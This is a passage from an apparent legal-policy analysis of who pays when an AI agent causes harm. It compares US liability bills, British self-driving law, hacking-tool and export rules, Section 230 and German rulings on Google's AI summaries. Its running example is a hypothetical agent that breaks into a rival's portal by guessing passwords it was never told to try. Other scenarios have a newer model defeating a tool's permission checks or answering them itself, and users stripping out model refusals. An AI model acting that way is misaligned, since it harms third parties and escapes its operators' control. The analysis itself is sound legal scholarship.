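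The developer would not be liable under it either, because the rival's loss is far too small. Even thousands of similar break-ins in a year might not meet the threshold, since the victims would mostly lose business rather than property. The threshold addresses the complaint that strict liability would burden everyday uses of AI, but victims of ordinary harms would still have to rely on existing law.

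### The proposals compared

Three bills or drafts before Congress would make developers liable for harm caused by AI systems or agents. The table lists them alongside the institute's two model bills.

| Proposal | Status | When the developer is liable | When the operator is liable | Harm covered | Tool author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 | Careless design or warnings, a broken warranty, or a dangerous defect despite all possible care | Substantial modification or intentional misuse, or when the developer cannot be made to answer | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional | Probably covered as a "developer" |
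| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 2026 | No reasonable safeguards, and it knew or should have known the agent could hack | Knowing or reckless use | Hacking damage and loss | Probably not covered |
| CLAIM Act | House discussion draft, October 2026 | Harm by its agents, even if it took reasonable care | Summaries mention only developers | Harm by agents | Probably not covered |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model bill for states, July 2026 | A defect under state product liability law | If the model was defective and the operator's conduct was a legal cause of the harm | Whatever state product liability law covers | Probably not covered |
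| ARCH Act | Model bill for states, July 2026 | Catastrophic harm, without fault or defect | Exempt | Catastrophic harm only | Exempt |

The AI LEAD Act would solve one of the rival's main problems, because it counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm. But although its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", its section on lawsuits gives the right to sue only to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The rival is a company, so it might have to persuade an attorney general to act, and even then the bill provides for compensation only "on behalf of individuals".

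The bill treats operators leniently. A deployer takes on a developer's liability if it substantially modifies the system, or if its intentional misuse of the system causes the harm. If the developer expected customers to connect tools to its model, the retailer did neither. The court would then have to dismiss the retailer on request, however careless it had been, as long as the developer was in the case, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. The rival could still try to sue the retailer for ordinary negligence under state law. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, though the retailer might argue that they do.

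If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the retailer takes its place and owes whatever the developer would have owed. It may then seek reimbursement from the developer. The rule protects victims at the expense of operators, who have a reason to choose developers that can pay. (Where both are at fault, the bill makes each "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" its own conduct caused. That wording is puzzling, since joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole.)

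The bill may also apply to the volunteer. It defines an AI system to include any "tool, or utility" that facilitates actions by "algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)", which covers the login tester and much other software. It defines a developer as anyone who designs or codes such a system for others to use. The bill has no exception for free software, and its strict liability applies to "sale or distribution", so giving the program away would not exempt the volunteer. The volunteer could still argue that a login tester that works as described is not defective. The drafters were writing about products such as chatbots and may not have meant to include volunteers.

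It is also unclear how often claimants would need to prove a safer design. They would not have to if the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable", but Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not define the phrase.

Hawley's later bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, is about hacking. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to impose civil and criminal liability on both operators and developers of agents, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss, which Roll Call describes more simply as reckless deployment.

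The developer can therefore be liable for something close to negligence, while the operator must have a guiltier state of mind. In the login case, the retailer might escape liability because it was careless but perhaps never thought about the danger, while the developer would have to show that its safeguards were reasonable. Someone who supplies a hacking-capable agent to thousands of customers arguably should meet a higher standard than any one of them. But prison is harder to justify under a standard close to negligence, and Murphy has said that executives could face jail.

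Reports disagree about whether the senators have introduced the bill. Hawley's office said they had "announced" the legislation, in a release that Targeted News Service carried on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026) wrote the same day, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that they had introduced it. A day later, LaCasse wrote only that they planned to, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

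Representative Lori Trahan's proposal goes further in one respect, because it would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Targeted News Service gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act and describes it as a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The rival is such a third party. The volunteer would presumably not be liable, since a login tester on its own is not an agent.

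LaCasse reports that Paul Ohm, the Georgetown professor who testified to the Senate about hacking law, recommended a different limit, with both developers and deployers strictly liable only for serious physical injury or death. Under that rule, the rival would again have to prove negligence. Congress had not settled the matter by 2 December 2026, when Rossini wrote in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) that "essential legal liability gaps" remained, especially for model developers.

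### Self-driving cars in Britain

British law on self-driving cars is a precedent for moving responsibility from the user to the maker as a machine takes over more of the work. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", to take responsibility for how an authorised car drives itself. This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. That person must still insure the car and take back control when prompted.

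Applied to agents, a retailer would be like a driver while its employee approves every call, but more like a passenger once the agent works unattended, and responsibility would then pass to the developer. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill contains a similar scale. It calls for approval of each action when a person directs the model, real-time monitoring when a person supervises it, and limits built in at the design stage when it runs autonomously.

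But the British system depends on a regulator that checks each type of vehicle in advance and specifies where and how it may drive itself. No one has approved the retailer's agent for any particular task, and the retailer chose to let it run unattended. It is also unclear who would correspond to the authorised entity. If the retailer built its own agent from a general-purpose model, the retailer may be closer to a car maker that bought an engine than to a passenger.

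Britain also has someone other than the manufacturer pay victims first. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a self-driving car's insurer compensates the people the car injures, and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The insurer can limit what it pays the policyholder, or recover money from them, if they altered the software without permission or failed to install an update they knew was critical to safety. These rules cover injury and property damage, so a business in the rival's position would still have no claim for lost sales. The precedent supports protecting users from blame for a machine's driving more clearly than it supports making the developer answer every claim.

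### Unseen uses and withheld models

Developers object that they cannot see what their customers are doing. The developer in the login case did not know who owned the portal or what the employee was allowed to look at. Even if it ran the model on its own servers and screened every request, a string of password attempts would look much like an administrator's test.

That is a good defence to a claim that the developer should have stopped this particular break-in. It is a weaker answer to the design argument, because a safeguard in the model can use information that the developer's staff never see. The model's input included the employee's instruction and the locked page. If those did not show whether the retailer had permission, the model could have asked. An operator that lied in reply would be misusing the model intentionally, and would be liable even under the AI LEAD Act.

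Liability might also push developers to monitor their customers more closely, which would reduce some risks but expose a lot of confidential business information. A design safeguard avoids that exposure, so courts would do better to focus on how a developer trained its model than on how closely it monitored its customers.

A second objection is that strict liability would discourage developers from releasing useful models. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill "would set American AI and the economy back". The worry is economically sound. A developer that charges a customer 100 euros for work worth 1,000 receives only part of the benefit, but under strict liability it could have to pay for all of the harm. It might then withhold a model that does more good than harm. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*,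 considers these external benefits important when the harm comes from misuse, and discusses malfunctions separately.

How much a developer would hold back depends on how common and how large the losses are. If one business customer in 100,000 caused a loss like the rival's each year, the developer could cover it by charging every customer nine euros more a year, and few would cancel over that. But careful customers would be paying for careless ones, and the retailer would have less reason to restrict its tools, unless the developer charged risky customers more or could recover money from them afterwards. Rare but enormous losses are harder to cover, since neither the developer nor an insurer may be able to pay for them.

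By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This would encourage release and disclosure. But a developer could publish a thorough report on a model that breaks into portals and still qualify, because the conditions in the bill's synopsis cover the developer's state of mind and publications, not the model's behavior.

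### Models that others can alter

The argument for developer liability is weakest for open-weight models. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can run the model on their own computers or retrain it. Users can also remove the model's refusals. 葉 reports that this technique came up at the Senate hearing on rogue agents. The developer cannot recall or update the copies, and is no longer the only one who can change which requests the model refuses.

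The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill has a narrow exception for models that someone else has "substantially altered". The developer must prove that the alteration caused the harm and that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen the change. The exception does not cover changes that the developer should have known its release would make possible. Since people in the field know that users can strip out refusals, the exception would rarely protect the developer of an open model. Under the ARCH Act, that developer would also remain strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of its model. The AI LEAD Act exempts a developer from strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by a modification that the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate.

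These rules make sense if the developer's decisive choice was to publish the weights. A company that expects to pay for harm done with altered copies may keep its most dangerous models private or try to make refusals harder to remove. But the same rules would also discourage the release of less dangerous models, which researchers and small businesses can inspect and adapt.

Suppose the retailer had downloaded an open model and removed its refusals before connecting the login tester. The retailer's design choice would then have let the model break in, so the reason for blaming the developer would apply to the retailer instead. If a hobbyist had removed the refusals and posted the altered model online, the AI LEAD Act would treat the hobbyist as a developer, because its definition includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for others to use. The hobbyist would probably be unable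 to pay 900,000 euros. If the original developer were also abroad and beyond the court's reach, the retailer would have to pay what the developers would have owed.

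## Whether the tool author should answer

The volunteer created the login tester and also chose how to release it. Posting the code for anyone to copy took less work than hosting the program and checking its users, but the volunteer gave up all control over who would use it.

That choice is the main reason for holding a tool author responsible. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Andreas Happe, Jürgen Cito and Jasmin Wachter apply the maxim "first, do no harm" to security software. An author who follows it should withhold a tool that helps attackers much more than defenders. They also discuss a stricter idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, under which everyone who helped cause a morally significant outcome starts out fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. Floridi allows exceptions, but having meant no harm would not be enough to excuse the volunteer.

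The login tester probably satisfies the maxim. Hydra, a free program that does much the same thing, has been available for more than twenty years, and a capable model can write a login tester in minutes. Withholding this one would therefore have hindered intruders very little.

A better criticism of the volunteer is that the tester should, by default, have rejected every address until an administrator entered it in a settings file that the agent could not edit. An intruder would have deleted this check, but the retailer only wanted to test its own staff accounts, so it would have entered its own addresses and had no reason to remove the limit. Happe and colleagues similarly argue that requiring human approval protects well-meaning operators from accidents but does not stop malicious ones, who can approve the attack.

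### Defenders, volunteers and unknown users

Publishing dual-use tools helps defenders as well as intruders, and AI has made defenders' work far more productive. Happe and colleagues cite Mozilla, which began using an Anthropic model to look for flaws in its Firefox browser and reported 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. But they expect attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, partly because attacks cost much less than defence. If they are right, the benefit to defenders is a weaker argument for publishing a new attack tool today than it was a few years ago.

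Authors who publish a tool cannot choose its users. Suppose 20,000 people download the login tester, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a loss like the rival's. At least one of them will almost certainly do so, but the volunteer has no reason to suspect any particular person. On average they would cause 20 losses, totalling 18 million euros, and the volunteer's one-third share would be 6 million. A developer can cover expected losses by raising its prices, but the volunteer charges nothing. A sensible volunteer would stop publishing, and nearly 20,000 harmless users would lose the tool.

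Many volunteers could not investigate their users. cURL, a free networking tool that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in early 2026 because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed its maintainers. Happe and colleagues report that about 15% of submissions had been successful over the long term, but only 5% were in 2025. The maintainers could hardly vet everyone who downloads the tool as well.

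These arguments protect volunteers better than they protect companies. Amazon's cloud division, for example, has sold an autonomous penetration-testing service since March 2026. Such a service tries to break into a system, normally with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A company that sells one has contracts and revenue, so it can require customers to prove that they own the target and can insure itself against mistakes. EU product liability law makes a similar distinction by excluding free and open-source software supplied outside a business.

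### An old tool with a new model

Agents may change what tool authors can reasonably foresee. Happe and colleagues argue that security tools built around a language model are open-ended in their actions, their impact and their users. The model may act differently each time it runs. A traditional attack program exploits one flaw in one product, whereas an agent tries to exploit whatever flaws it finds. Agents also take much less skill to use, so the author can predict little about who will use them.

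Earlier tools usually had limits that contained the danger. A network scanner can have catastrophic effects in a power plant, but few people can get near the plant's control systems. Metasploit, a well-known collection of ready-made attacks, made hacking easier for beginners, but its attacks were fixed and a person chose the target. Agents remove all of these limits. They also make responsible publication harder. Someone who writes an attack on one product can warn its maker and wait for a repair, but someone who releases a general-purpose agent has nobody in particular to warn.

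The login tester on its own is much closer to Metasploit. It does one thing, and trying the same passwords on the same page normally gives the same result. The retailer assembled the agent, which was open-ended. But the volunteer published the tester as an MCP server for models to call, so cannot claim to have expected a person to choose every target.

Happe and colleagues imagine a tool author who writes a penetration-testing agent and uses the best safeguards available to keep it within the systems it has permission to test. Later, an operator installs a stronger model, or the provider upgrades the existing one, and the new model gets around these safeguards. The example assumes that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the model's new ability or how it would defeat the safeguards. Happe and colleagues conclude that the tool author still helped cause any resulting harm but deserves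 much less blame, because blame would be "backdating accountability" to a time when the tool author could neither foresee nor prevent the harm.

The conclusion follows if the assumption holds, but fewer authors can rely on that assumption each year. Happe and Cito's own research agent, cochise, became 16 to 25 times more successful with the generation of models released around November 2025. Anyone who had seen that result could expect the next generation to be more dangerous too. The author might still not know how a future model would get around a particular safeguard, but being able to foresee the type of harm is generally enough, as it is for the developer.

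The author's responsibility also depends on the kind of safeguard they chose. Suppose the login tester asked for confirmation that the user had permission before it tried a new site. The retailer's original model might have passed that question on to an employee, while its replacement might answer yes itself. The volunteer should have foreseen this, since the program was meant for models to call. A settings file that only an administrator can edit is much safer. If a new model broke into that file, the volunteer would have a good excuse, and the retailer would have to explain why it installed the model without testing it alongside its existing tools.

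Authors also learn more after release. If the volunteer publishes a second version after hearing that people used the first for break-ins, the volunteer can't be excused on the grounds that nobody originally expected them. A volunteer who has abandoned the project is in a different position, because they can't recall the copies that other people already have.

Happe and colleagues recommend that tool authors test with at least two models and disclose the exact versions. They also want authors to publish a safety review that lists what the tool should refuse to do and what it cannot reliably refuse. A volunteer could manage most of these steps. They would also help settle later disputes, because an operator that connects an untested model would know it was going beyond what the author had checked.

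### Criminal laws on hacking tools

Criminal law already covers people who supply hacking tools, but usually requires proof that they wanted someone to commit a crime. The main international rule is Article 6 of the 2001 Budapest Convention, reprinted with an explanatory report in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). It requires countries to criminalise making or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" computer offences such as illegal access. The offence applies only if the supplier acts intentionally, without right, and "with intent that it be used for the purpose of committing" one of those offences.

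In debating dual-use tools, the drafters rejected a rule covering only tools made exclusively for crime. They thought it would be nearly impossible to enforce, because prosecutors would struggle to prove a tool's purpose. They also rejected a rule covering every tool, because guilt would then have depended on intent alone. They compromised on the word "primarily", which, according to the explanatory report, should exclude most dual-use tools. Article 6 also exempts tools for authorised testing. The volunteer is therefore not liable under Article 6. Expecting a stranger to misuse the program is not enough for liability, because the offence requires direct intent, according to the report.

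The convention is stricter about passwords. Countries may opt out of most of Article 6, but they must criminalise distributing passwords with the intent that someone use them to commit an offence. A volunteer who bundled the login tester with a list of stolen passwords would face greater legal risk.

British law goes further. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 criminalises making or supplying a program "intending it to be used to commit, or to assist in" hacking. It also criminalises supplying a program "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way, even if the supplier hopes it will not be. Either offence carries up to two years in prison.

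It is unclear what "likely" means. According to *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, the Home Office told Parliament that it would be a 50% test, but the guidance for prosecutors left the figure out. The login tester has had about 20 misuses in 20,000 downloads, which is far below 50% if a court considers each user separately. But if the court considers whether anyone will misuse it, someone almost certainly will, as with any popular security tool.

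The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, avoids that result by listing questions for prosecutors to consider: whether the author developed the tool solely for crime, whether many people use it legitimately, and whether the suspect sent it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. Mere suspicion that someone will misuse the tool is not enough. Open posting would count against the volunteer, although it is also how a free tool gains legitimate users. One defendant in the guidance, Lewys Martin, pleaded guilty to the tool offence among others. But his case involved attacks on the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police, so it is of little help in judging people who only supply tools.

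More recent international rules also require intent, as the Budapest Convention does. *Section 42*, an official note on a 2015 amendment to the British act, quotes an EU directive that covers supplying tools "with the intention that it be used to commit" an offence. The UN adopted a cybercrime convention in 2024. Article 11, as printed in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), closely follows the Budapest wording. It requires "the intent that the device, including a program," serve to commit an offence, and also exempts authorised testing. The convention is not yet in force. Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026) reports that 96 countries had signed it by 4 December 2026, but only three of the required 40 had ratified it. The United States had not signed.

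The volunteer is very unlikely to be guilty under any of these rules, but might still owe the rival money.

### Export controls and what the exporter knows

Unlike these criminal laws, export controls impose duties on suppliers who do not intend to help anyone commit a crime. Governments decide which exports need a licence, and exporters must check their sales against the rules. Some controls depend on the item, and an exporter needs a licence to send a listed product to certain countries even if the buyer is harmless. Others depend on the end use. Under *Title 15* of the US federal regulations, for example, an exporter needs a licence to send even an unlisted item to most countries if it knows that the item will contribute to certain nuclear activities. Governments also list end users, such as companies with links to foreign weapons programmes, and require licences for exports to them.

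End-use controls depend heavily on what counts as knowing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that licenses dual-use exports, defines knowledge in *Part 772*. As quoted by Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, the definition includes "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard of facts" or "willful avoidance of facts", so an exporter gains nothing by deliberately not asking what a suspicious buyer wants. In 2004 the bureau proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing "high probability". That would have brought the definition closer to negligence, but the version on the blog keeps the older wording.

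Suppose the retailer's employee had asked the volunteer how to slow the login tester down so that another company's website would not lock the account. If the volunteer had explained how without asking any questions, that would look a lot like wilful avoidance. But when thousands of people download the program anonymously, the volunteer has no suspicious buyer to question.

US export rules would generally not apply to the login tester. They exempt most published software, including programs that anyone may download from a public website and pass on freely, though special conditions apply to some encryption software. The volunteer might have to consider the rules before sending an unpublished version to a foreign customer, but not before posting the program publicly. British prosecutors, by contrast, may count open posting against a supplier. The US exemption protects research and public discussion,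 and no licensing office could vet every visitor to a public website, so the exemption does not show that publishing a tool is safe.

The EU has a broader rule for surveillance products. Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821 can require a licence for a cyber-surveillance item that is not on the EU's control list. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes two ways this can happen. The authorities may tell an exporter that it needs a licence. Alternatively, if an exporter discovers through its own checks that the buyer intends to use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, it must inform the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

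Under the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), an exporter counts as aware only if it knows that the buyer plans to misuse the product; knowing that misuse is possible is not enough. But the exporter must still take steps to learn enough to assess the risk. The guidelines list warning signs, including marketing that mentions covert surveillance, reports that others have misused a similar product, and a buyer with obvious ties to a repressive government. They also encourage exporters to review how the buyer intends to use the product and whether it might end up with someone else.

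The login tester falls outside Article 5, which covers only products designed mainly for the covert surveillance of people. The guidelines generally exclude network security products.

### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each country then puts into its own law. In December 2013, after reports that companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the group added a control on "intrusion software". The control covered products for creating, delivering or operating such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

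The United States proposed its own version in May 2015, and security researchers objected strongly. Researchers often have to explain how to exploit a flaw to report it convincingly, and the proposed rule could have required a licence to send that explanation to a software maker abroad. Happe and colleagues note that the control also threatened bug-bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders, often in other countries, to report flaws. A licence that takes weeks would arrive too late for a company that needs to repair a flaw within days.

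The United States decided not to adopt the control as written and went back to its Wassenaar partners. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the software control. According to the Council of the European Union, it now covers products designed or adapted specifically to create intrusion software, deliver it or exercise "command and control" over it. The Council's guidelines add that the controls are not meant to affect security researchers. The software control probably wouldn't cover the login tester, because the tester doesn't install anything on the portal or take control of it.

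The US rule followed in October 2021 and took effect in March 2022. A broad exception allows many cybersecurity exports without an individual licence, but it excludes some countries and government buyers. An exporter also cannot use the exception if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the product on a computer system without the owner's authorisation.

The 2013 control caused trouble mainly because it depended so heavily on what the technology could do, which is much the same for defenders and attackers. The later versions work better because they also depend on purpose and permission. A civil rule could easily repeat the original mistake if it made tool authors liable for publishing anything that can break into a system. Happe and colleagues recommend that any future control exempt research and define the controlled products narrowly, and that security researchers help draft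 it.

### Model weights

The United States also tried to apply export controls to AI models themselves. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule did not cover models with published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

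That left no working licence requirement specific to model weights, although general controls on end uses and end users could still apply to unpublished weights. The department said it would issue a replacement, so any later licence requirement for weights depends on whether it has done so.

As with the login tester, the most open release would have faced the least control. A developer might have needed a licence to send secret weights to one foreign data centre, but not to post similar weights online. Once the weights are public, the government no longer has a transfer to license. But publication can make harm more likely, so a civil court would have no reason to treat it as a complete defence.

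### Export rules in a civil claim

A civil court could still borrow the export definition of knowledge. The volunteer would not be liable merely because somebody was bound to misuse the program, but could be liable after ignoring clear signs that a particular person planned to misuse it. The lists of warning signs would also help the court. The rival would have a much stronger claim if the volunteer had promised access to "any customer portal" on the download page, or if users had repeatedly reported that the program tested sites they had never chosen.

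End-use checks are reasonable for companies that sell tools to identifiable customers. Before selling a login tester, a company could ask which sites the customer owns, verify the answer and limit the program to those sites. It would be unreasonable to expect these checks for code that a volunteer gives away, unless a registry that lists the tool did them. The volunteer could still choose safe default settings, describe the risks honestly and respond to reports of misuse.

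Export rules are much less useful for deciding who should pay. They license transfers, and if an exporter breaks them, any fine goes to the government rather than to anyone harmed. The rules do not establish whether the export caused a loss or how several suppliers should share it, and they may not apply when the supplier and the customer are in the same country. Courts often allow a claimant to rely on a breach of a statute only if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. Export controls mainly protect national security and human rights, so a company that lost sales would have trouble relying on them. A licence also would not prove that the exporter had been careful, since officials may have approved the buyer without examining the program's default settings.

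The British government is considering the liability of a different group of software authors. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the budget of 28 October promised a consultation on insecure technology and on who should be liable for cyber breaches. In the login case, the company that built the rival's portal might then come under scrutiny if its software let a program try one password after another without locking the account. The rival would find that company more easily than it would find the volunteer, and the company could probably pay more.

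## The view that suppliers should answer only for what they knew or intended

On the view that suppliers should answer only for what they knew or intended, the volunteer and the developer are in much the same position as the retailer's internet provider. The provider carried every password the agent tried, yet few people would expect it to pay the rival. It sells the same connection to everyone, cannot tell break-ins from ordinary shopping and did nothing to encourage this break-in. The volunteer and the developer each supplied something with many lawful uses, and neither knew what the agent was about to do.

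The argument is strongest when a supplier has too many customers to watch and cannot tell the lawful ones from the rest. If it has to pay for harm it knew nothing about, it can reduce its risk only by restricting lawful and unlawful customers alike. *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) concerned an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices that somebody had shared music illegally over a subscriber's connection. Cox could match a connection to an account but not to a person. One account might serve a household, a coffee shop or a college dormitory, so closing it would have cut off everyone who used it.

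But suppliers can sometimes do more than they admit. During the same period, Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about. If that is true, a supplier can stop a lot of misuse without banning many people.

### Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act

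A newspaper is liable for what it prints, but a phone company is not liable for what its customers say. Schneier (2026) explains in *AI and Liability* that internet companies have long claimed to be whichever of the two suited them, and that Section 230, a 1996 American law, allowed this. Section 230 goes further than a rule that makes companies liable only for what they knew, because it can protect a company that knows exactly what its users have posted.

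The protection has three elements. The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", which covers most websites and probably a model that runs on its developer's servers. The claim must treat the defendant as the "publisher or speaker" of some information. The information must come from "another information content provider", meaning somebody else. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company that helped to write a statement loses its protection even if someone else wrote part of it.

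Websites help their users to write things all the time, so courts had to decide how much help is too much. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court considered a site that matched people looking for somewhere to live. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and filtered listings by the answers. The court held that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The compulsory questions did so, but an empty box for additional comments did not, even when users wrote discriminatory things in it. (Roommates.com eventually won, because the court decided in 2012 that the housing laws do not cover the choice of a roommate.)

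If a user pastes a false accusation into a model and asks it to correct the grammar, the defamatory content comes from the user. If the model invents the accusation, the developer's system has supplied what makes the text unlawful, which is a larger contribution than requiring users to answer a question. Summaries of other people's pages are harder to judge, but the developer has a fair argument for protection when a summary accurately repeats someone's lie, because the summary adds little to the illegality. Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, has said that it does not cover text generated by AI, but courts need not follow a legislator's later opinion.

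The protection probably fails at the second element for the rival's claim, because the rival objects to a break-in, not to anything the developer published. The developer could reply that a tool call is text, which it merely passed on to the retailer's software. But the rival says the developer should have trained its model differently, not that it should have reviewed or deleted anybody's writing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two young men who died in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. An appeals court held that Section 230 did not apply, because the claim concerned the product's design. The developer would also struggle with the third element, since the employee asked for prices and the model chose the address and the passwords.

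Suppose the retailer found the login tester through a registry, a website that lists other people's tools. Section 230 fits the registry much better. A claim that it should have removed the listing treats it as the publisher of the volunteer's description and code. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have generally held that a complaint does not end the protection, so the registry could ignore a warning and still be protected. App stores are in a similar position. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), users lost cryptocurrency through a fake wallet app, and an appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims that Apple should not have offered the app. It did not bar claims about Apple's own assurances that its store was safe, though those failed for other reasons. Section 230 would likewise not bar claims about a badge saying "safe for unsupervised agents" that the registry itself had awarded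 the tester.

The volunteer gets no help from Section 230, having written both the program and its description.

### The EU's rule for hosts

A safe harbour is a rule that shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act provides one for companies that store information at a customer's request. Unlike Section 230, it depends on what the host knows. The host is protected if it does not actually know of the illegal content or activity and, for damages claims, is also unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it finds out, it keeps the protection only if it promptly removes the material or blocks access to it. Another article forbids governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store.

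A host can also lose protection by playing an active role that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that eBay could not rely on an earlier version of the safe harbour for sales listings it had helped optimise or promote.

A registry that stores listings for tool authors qualifies for the safe harbour fairly easily. Sorting listings by downloads is probably neutral, but writing a recommendation for the login tester and putting it on the front page may not be. If the rival complained after the break-in, the registry would know that somebody had misused the tester, but not that the listing was illegal, because the program is lawful. Under the Act, a notice gives a host knowledge only if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. But if a listing came with a file of stolen passwords,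 the registry would have to take it down quickly. A registry that lost the safe harbour would be liable only if the rival had a claim under national law.

The developer can hardly rely on Article 6 for its model's output, because the model generated that output and no customer supplied it. A break-in is also not something a host stores. The developer does store data such as customers' conversations, but the rival's loss did not come from that data.

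### Google's AI summaries

A German court considered Article 6 in a judgment of 28 May 2026. Two related publishing companies had complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. When someone typed one publisher's name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary then began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices, including subscription traps. It had confused the publishers with unrelated companies, and its first source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

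The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google answered that it could not process a complaint sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a similar summary. Google argued in court that it was only displaying other people's information, and that it had to act only once it knew of an obvious violation.

LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The summaries used their own words and structure, and above all they made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and was the only one able to influence its algorithms. Article 6 therefore did not protect it, because it was doing more than hosting. (The court added that Article 6 leaves room for injunctions in any case.)

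Germany's highest civil court had earlier spared search engines from checking results in advance, because people need them to cope with the mass of information online and the search engines have no contact with the people who wrote the pages. The Munich judges did not think this reasoning applied, because people can search without AI summaries and Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. The links did not help Google either, because a reader who sees a complete answer has little reason to check it. The publishers also could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers might have had no remedy against anyone.

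Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but not the theory of liability. The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation, but awarded no damages. German law does not require fault for such an order. The rival, by contrast, wants 900,000 euros. The court did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google said on 12 June it would appeal and described the case as being about "specific and narrow errors". No appeal decision had been reported by early December.

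By Schneier's figures, with mistakes in about 10% of summaries and more than five trillion searches a year, Google would produce about 16,000 wrong summaries every second. This is an overestimate because it assumes that every search produces a summary, but people plainly could not check every summary in advance. The court mentioned automated controls, which might catch a claim that appears in none of the sources but would help less when a source is itself wrong.

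Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) took a very different view of the same product. A company in a perfume group sued Google for trade mark infringement because Google's AI, when asked for imitations of the company's perfumes, listed sellers of them. Infringement requires that the defendant control the use of the mark and use it in its own commercial communication. The court found that Google did neither. Google had only created the technical conditions for a summary whose content depended on what third parties had published and what the user had asked. The court thought users would understand this and would not take the text for Google's own advertising.

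The law firm Grünecker prefers this approach. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) warns that attributing every summary to the search company could lead to overly restrictive moderation. It also suggests that the duty to check after a complaint may matter more in practice than whose statement a summary is. The Berlin claimant had expressly chosen not to argue that Google ignored a warning.

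The two judgments conflict less than they appear to. They applied different laws, and the Berlin summaries described products that were on sale, while the Munich summaries contained made-up information. The login case is closer to Munich in that the agent guessed passwords for the rival's portal without an instruction to do so from any web page or from the employee.

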